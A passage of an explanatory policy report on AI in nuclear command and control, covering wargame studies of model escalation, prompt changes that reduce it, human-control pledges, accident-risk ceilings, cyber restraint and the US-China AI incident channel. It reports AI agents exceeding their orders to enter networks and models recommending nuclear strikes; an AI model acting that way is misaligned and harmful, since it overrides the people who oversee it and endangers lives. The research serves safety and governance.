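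Few studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues had humans and models play the same game, but it did not allow players to use nuclear weapons. In the human wargame on cyber weapons described earlier, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in the more severe scenario. That is far below Payne's figures, but the crisis and the rules were different, and the human players did not face real consequences either. Models also change quickly, and none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

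There is no evidence that any state lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear powers, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. The rates of nuclear use in these experiments are therefore not estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful because they show what makes the same model's answers change, which matters to anyone who asks a model for advice.

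### Advice to human staff

Answers that vary between runs are a practical problem for military staff. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of receiving that recommendation. If five offices ask separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will receive it. An officer who already favours the threat can keep asking until the model recommends it. A president or senior adviser might not know how many other answers the model had given, and automation bias could discourage them from asking.

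Questions put to a model during a crisis are likely to mention a deadline and a threat to the country's survival. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. These effects are much smaller than the shift in GPT-5.2's play under Payne's deadlines, but a single question applies less pressure than a losing game.

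Staff might also ask a model to predict what an opponent will do. If models exaggerate North Korea's readiness to use nuclear weapons, they could make an American president more likely to believe that an attack is coming. Models can also underestimate a threat. In one of Payne's games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 struck.

Models that are free to write their own options or recommendations may be more willing to compromise than Payne's games suggest, in which the models left out concessions. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 28 of 72 in the other areas. In those answers, they mostly combined the existing options or added conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. Every such answer about arms control proposed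 conditional cooperation.

Panda and Reddie see better uses for language models in wargames with human players. People would still make the decisions, but a model could write the scenario, suggest how an opponent might respond to a plan, or search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns.

### Making models less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could make a model escalate less. They repeated Rivera's game from the calm opening with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and scored actions from −2 for reducing tension to 60 for a nuclear attack. They changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and separately added short instructions to the prompt.

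| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

When instructed to consider de-escalation, the model stopped using nuclear weapons altogether. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the average score by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

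The results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one scenario, with ten runs for each change. The researchers chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to control. However, they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

The same changes could fail with other models. A lower temperature makes answers more predictable, which helps only if the most likely answer is restrained. In the benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often. Asking a model to reflect can also make it more aggressive. When Touchent instructed Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English, the model's launch rate in the winning position rose from 40 to 93 per cent. A user could also deliberately prompt a model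 to give more aggressive advice.

Training may have a more lasting effect than prompts. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was cautious at first because it was trained on human ratings, though outsiders cannot confirm this. Its caution weakened under a deadline. Elbaum and Panter suggest training models further on specialist material or giving them selected documents to consult. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about restraint and how to end wars so that future models can learn from it, but nobody has tested whether this would work.

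Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that staff will use, because its instructions, documents and tools may make it behave differently from the model alone. They also recommend repeating each question and changing the country and the order of the options. Staff who test their system only once, on a calm scenario in English, could miss most of the problems these experiments found.

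## Measures to separate the domains and keep human control

Careful testing can show how a model's advice changes from prompt to prompt, but governments still have to decide which systems AI may connect and which decisions it may not make. Some proposed measures, such as separating data networks, help the state that adopts them whatever its rivals do. Others, such as a promise not to hack a rival's launch system, help little unless the rival makes and keeps the same promise, so verification matters much more for them.

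### Human control over nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American and Chinese experts had already agreed on this principle in unofficial talks on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, and they wrote a glossary, published in August 2024.

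If a state keeps a pledge to leave nuclear launch decisions to people, a false alarm cannot trigger a launch automatically. Governments have described in several ways what people must control.

| Text | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and American paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
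| US defence act, section 1638, December 2024 | The steps that carry out a president's decision on nuclear use | Policy statement in law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems that use AI | Not binding |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Major military actions | Oral |

Section 1638, which AI Frontiers cites as an American legal barrier to autonomous nuclear decisions, is a weak one because it prohibits no particular system and sets no penalty. It declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. Congress did not pass a bill introduced in 2023 that would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

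About 115 states voted for the UN resolution, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The United States had already committed to human control over nuclear use, but Russia had not joined either the 2022 paper or the Lima statement. The United States may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, or to the Assembly setting terms for US nuclear forces.

The newest understanding is the broadest and the least precise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on television after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first standard would prohibit a ship's gun from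 firing at an incoming missile by itself, while the second would probably allow it.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, wording that does not mention weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough.

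### What the pledge leaves open

A president could order a strike on the basis of a false warning, a mistaken intelligence report and a list of options written by a language model, and still comply fully with the Lima statement. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams similarly asks what meaningful human control would consist of if leaders depend on AI for their assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

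This question already arises in American practice. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, because they help to analyse large streams of data. The Lima statement does not restrict this use, and it does not cover a drone attack on a warning radar or an AI agent that breaks into a satellite network.

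Military writers often distinguish a person "in the loop", who must approve an action before a machine takes it, from a person "on the loop", who can only stop a machine that is already acting. Neither role guarantees enough time, a second source of information or a realistic chance to refuse. A government could test whether human control works in practice by feeding false AI output into exercises and counting how often officers reject it. Officers might often accept the false output because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems.

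Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Sheena Greitens asks the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz whether such pledges are credible or merely tactical, since it is hard to verify any use of AI in NC3. Software is harder to inspect than missile silos, which can be counted, because a computer's owner can install a different program an hour after inspectors leave.

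This matters less if leaders have little reason to break a pledge to keep people in charge. AI Frontiers gives two reasons why no sensible government would trust a machine with the decision to use nuclear weapons: an opponent could try to manipulate its inputs, and it would have no past nuclear wars to learn from. These are good reasons, but they also mean that most states would keep people in charge without a pledge. The state most likely to break one is a state that expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can respond, and a promise made in calmer times may not restrain it.

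### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan think pledges of human control create a false sense of security, because a state can keep them and still run a dangerous system. They would rather have states show that the chance of an accidental launch is below an agreed figure, such as the 1 in 10,000,000 a year mentioned earlier. This standard would cover every part of the system that could lead to an accident, including warning and intelligence.

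Their model is the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first prescribed equipment, such as a set number of backup systems, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study introduced such calculations, and interest in them grew after the accident at Three Mile Island. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of a reactor's operation. The Commission explains this approach with the example of a regulator who requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it.

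A rule about outcomes would suit AI because the technology changes quickly. It would also let the United States and China, whose command systems differ, accept the same standard.

Nobody can directly measure the risk of such a rare event. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000,000 a year, a state would need about 30 million years without an accident. Analysts therefore have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of the system's parts. Suppose a false report of an attack enters the system once a year, a backup fails to correct 1 in 1,000 of these reports, duty officers fail to catch 1 in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on 1 in 100 of the rest. The risk is then 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

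But if 1 false report in 10,000 defeats all three safeguards at once, perhaps because an intruder has planted matching evidence in several places, the risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the ceiling. Engineers could look for such cases by running the software through millions of simulated reports, but they could not run that many tests on officers and presidents who believe that missiles are coming.

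Nuclear power also gives reason for caution, and it at least has an operating record to compare with the calculations. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents with very large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the American benchmark. Neither accident happened in the United States, so the comparison does not show that American regulators were wrong, but reactors worldwide have been less safe than that benchmark would require.

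Saltini and Pan concede much of this, but argue that trying to quantify the risk would be worthwhile even if the attempt failed or showed that the lowest achievable risk was too high. Civil regulators also kept some fixed rules and layers of backup alongside their calculations. The method is probably more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. An analysis that finds a plausible route to disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year is a strong reason to change the design, whereas a result of 1 in 10,000,000 mostly shows that the analysts have not thought of a more likely route.

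The ceiling would be harder to verify than a simple pledge. To prove compliance, a state would have to show its rivals how its command system fails, information that an attacker could use. States could more realistically agree on a calculation method, apply it in private and compare general lessons.

### Separating nuclear from conventional command

Giving nuclear forces their own satellites, networks and software would keep a false entry in a conventional battle picture from reaching nuclear staff. An opponent could also disrupt a conventional campaign without damaging the systems that warn of a nuclear attack.

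American plans have tended toward integration rather than separation. The Arms Control Association reports that in October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces named "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" as a possible benefit of AI. A commander who can see both kinds of force in one picture can plan better. Separation would require expensive duplicate systems, and Schneider's work on networks suggests that a command network with only a nuclear role is a clearer target for a deliberate attack.

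Partial separation costs less. For example, a one-way data link sends warning data out to missile defence crews but lets nothing back in. This closes one route for intruders and corrupted data, but it doesn't protect the satellite that collected the data, which is still worth attacking because it is useful to conventional forces.

States could agree to keep their satellites out of zones around each other's high-altitude satellites, as James Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi proposed in 2021. If a zone extended 500 kilometres and an intruder approached at 100 metres a second, the owner would have nearly an hour and a half to ask what it was doing. Telescopes and radars on the ground can track objects in these orbits, so this is one of the few measures in this section that rivals could verify for themselves. The zones would not prevent jamming or a cyber attack on a ground station.

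A state can also keep its nuclear staff from using the same AI model as its conventional forces. Outsiders could not confirm this, but the state would still benefit because a single fault would be less likely to mislead both groups. The benefit could be smaller than expected, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Restraint in cyber operations

If states kept a promise not to break into each other's NC3, no government would find such an intrusion during a crisis, when it would be especially alarming. Unofficial talks have covered this too, but with less success than the principle of human control, which went from unofficial talks into a presidential statement. Jiang (2026) describes a joint report on cyber operations and nuclear command in which the Carnegie Endowment took part. He writes that American and Chinese experts called for attention to the risk,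 but that official policy did not reflect their points. One likely reason for the difference is that neither president had to change his plans to accept human control, since neither planned to let a machine launch missiles, whereas a promise not to break into NC3 would limit how both governments learn what is happening inside the other's nuclear forces.

Jiang adds that mutual trust on cybersecurity is very low, and that satellite internet services such as Starlink are making space security and cybersecurity harder to separate. A ban would have to specify whether it covered a commercial satellite that also carries military messages.

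A ban on intrusions would be hard to verify because violations leave so little trace. If a defender discovers 1 intrusion in 5 and can prove who was responsible in half of those cases, a single violation has a 10 per cent chance of exposure. Ten independent violations have a 65 per cent chance of at least one exposure, so a ban might deter constant probing but not one carefully prepared intrusion, which is the kind Gartzke and Lindsay fear most. A rule that allowed spying but forbade sabotage would be easier for governments to accept but almost impossible to enforce, because both begin with the same access.

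A state still has selfish reasons not to interfere with an opponent's nuclear command and warning systems. If war comes, it will want the opponent's leaders to be able to order their forces to stop, and it will not want them to be warned of missiles that do not exist. These reasons are strongest for a state that has no hope of disarming its opponent.

A narrower rule, aimed at agents that exceed their orders, would require a person to authorise any attack on NC3 that uses AI. It is hard to decide what that person should approve. If an agent takes 5,000 actions in a night and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take about 42 hours. Approving the whole operation in advance is practical but does not prevent the agent from doing something unexpected later. A compromise is to make the agent stop before it enters listed systems, but it would have to recognise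 them, and a server that feeds a warning radar may look like any other. The 2026 incidents suggest that technical limits on where an agent can go would be safer than relying on its judgement.

The rule could also make honest mistakes harder to explain. In the earlier example of an intruder in a satellite network, leaders were 86 per cent sure that the intrusion was deliberate once it had been traced to the opponent. They had initially assumed a 10 per cent chance that an agent had exceeded its orders. If a published rule had persuaded them that this chance was only 2 per cent, they would be 97 per cent sure. Their greater certainty is an improvement if the rule works, but it is dangerous if the rule is mostly not followed, because they could mistake an agent's error for a deliberate intrusion.

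### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also says that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review that brought the two groups together could trace where AI output enters the chain of advice, including from programs that nobody classes as nuclear. The review would not cut any links itself, but it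 could reveal ones the government would otherwise not know to cut, such as the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship.

A state can review its own systems without a treaty or foreign inspectors. But Sagan found in Cold War archives that armed forces have reasons to play down their own near-accidents, which weakens such reviews. Reviewers therefore need access to secret records, and their careers should not depend on the commands they examine. If a review takes place every five years and a supplier replaces its AI model every six months, nine out of ten versions will enter service without being reviewed. So reviewers would have to set tests that each new version must pass, as well as judge the current one.

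A review can also reveal weaknesses to an opponent if its findings leak, so other states will usually have to trust that it was done well. States could still tell each other that a review had taken place and what questions it covered.

### Incident hotlines and the US–China dialogue

A hotline addresses how an opponent interprets an event, which is the link between the domains that engineers cannot remove. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, although neither of the official passages it quotes mentions nuclear weapons.

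The channel is part of a wider dialogue that has moved slowly. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the last official talks on AI had taken place in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House then promised another session "by November". United Daily News later gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the session as scheduled.

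Bessent set out what he wanted from the talks on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, also thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. This would reduce the number of incidents to report.

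Much of the practical work on the channel remains to be done. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government first needs a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then, he says, agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably on technical staff to run the channel. He thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that closes a hospital.

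The choice of threshold matters for nuclear risk. An agent that quietly enters a network connected to a warning system may cause no harm that meets Chan's threshold, but still frighten the network's owner more than the closure of a hospital would. Melanie Sisson, lead author on *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint article by American and Chinese members of the unofficial dialogue, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. This is sensible, but someone must first recognise what has happened. OpenAI needed about a week to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, and no channel between governments could have passed on that news sooner.

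A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by technical staff and used for routine incidents might be more reliable, since the staff would already know each other and refusing a call would be a less obvious political gesture.

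Russia is outside this arrangement. At the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers, also in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a three-way mechanism for crisis communication, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date. Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

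### The case against limits

One of the weaker arguments against limits is that they would threaten the American lead in AI. Trump says that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. But none of the measures above would slow the development of commercial models much, and Bessent himself said that the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

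A military version of the argument is stronger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent does. If one side requires human approval for every strike and the other does not, the first could lose a battle of drones and air defences. This argument applies to fast conventional fighting but hardly to a nuclear order, because software could save a president only minutes and a state with secure submarines does not need to hurry.

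A ban on AI in early warning would cut a dangerous link, but it would also rule out software that catches false alarms. A blanket exclusion of AI from NC3 is therefore a poor choice for a state whose warning system is old or unreliable. Requiring the AI's output to be kept separate from the raw sensor data, so that officers can compare the two, would preserve more of the benefit.

Governments could also spend scarce diplomatic effort on promises that change nothing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations allow, though he sees value in talks that help each government understand the dangers. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants governments to do much more, and to act immediately, before AI erodes human control over nuclear decisions. Brookings' *From Geneva*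 (2026) offers some support for a middle position, reporting that mutual interest rather than trust has kept the unofficial dialogue going through periods of tension.

CNAS (2026) recommended in May that Washington reaffirm human control and move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level specialists. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, so these specialists might begin by developing some. American and Chinese officials could work through the scenarios together without revealing how their own systems operate, and would learn which events would most alarm the other side.
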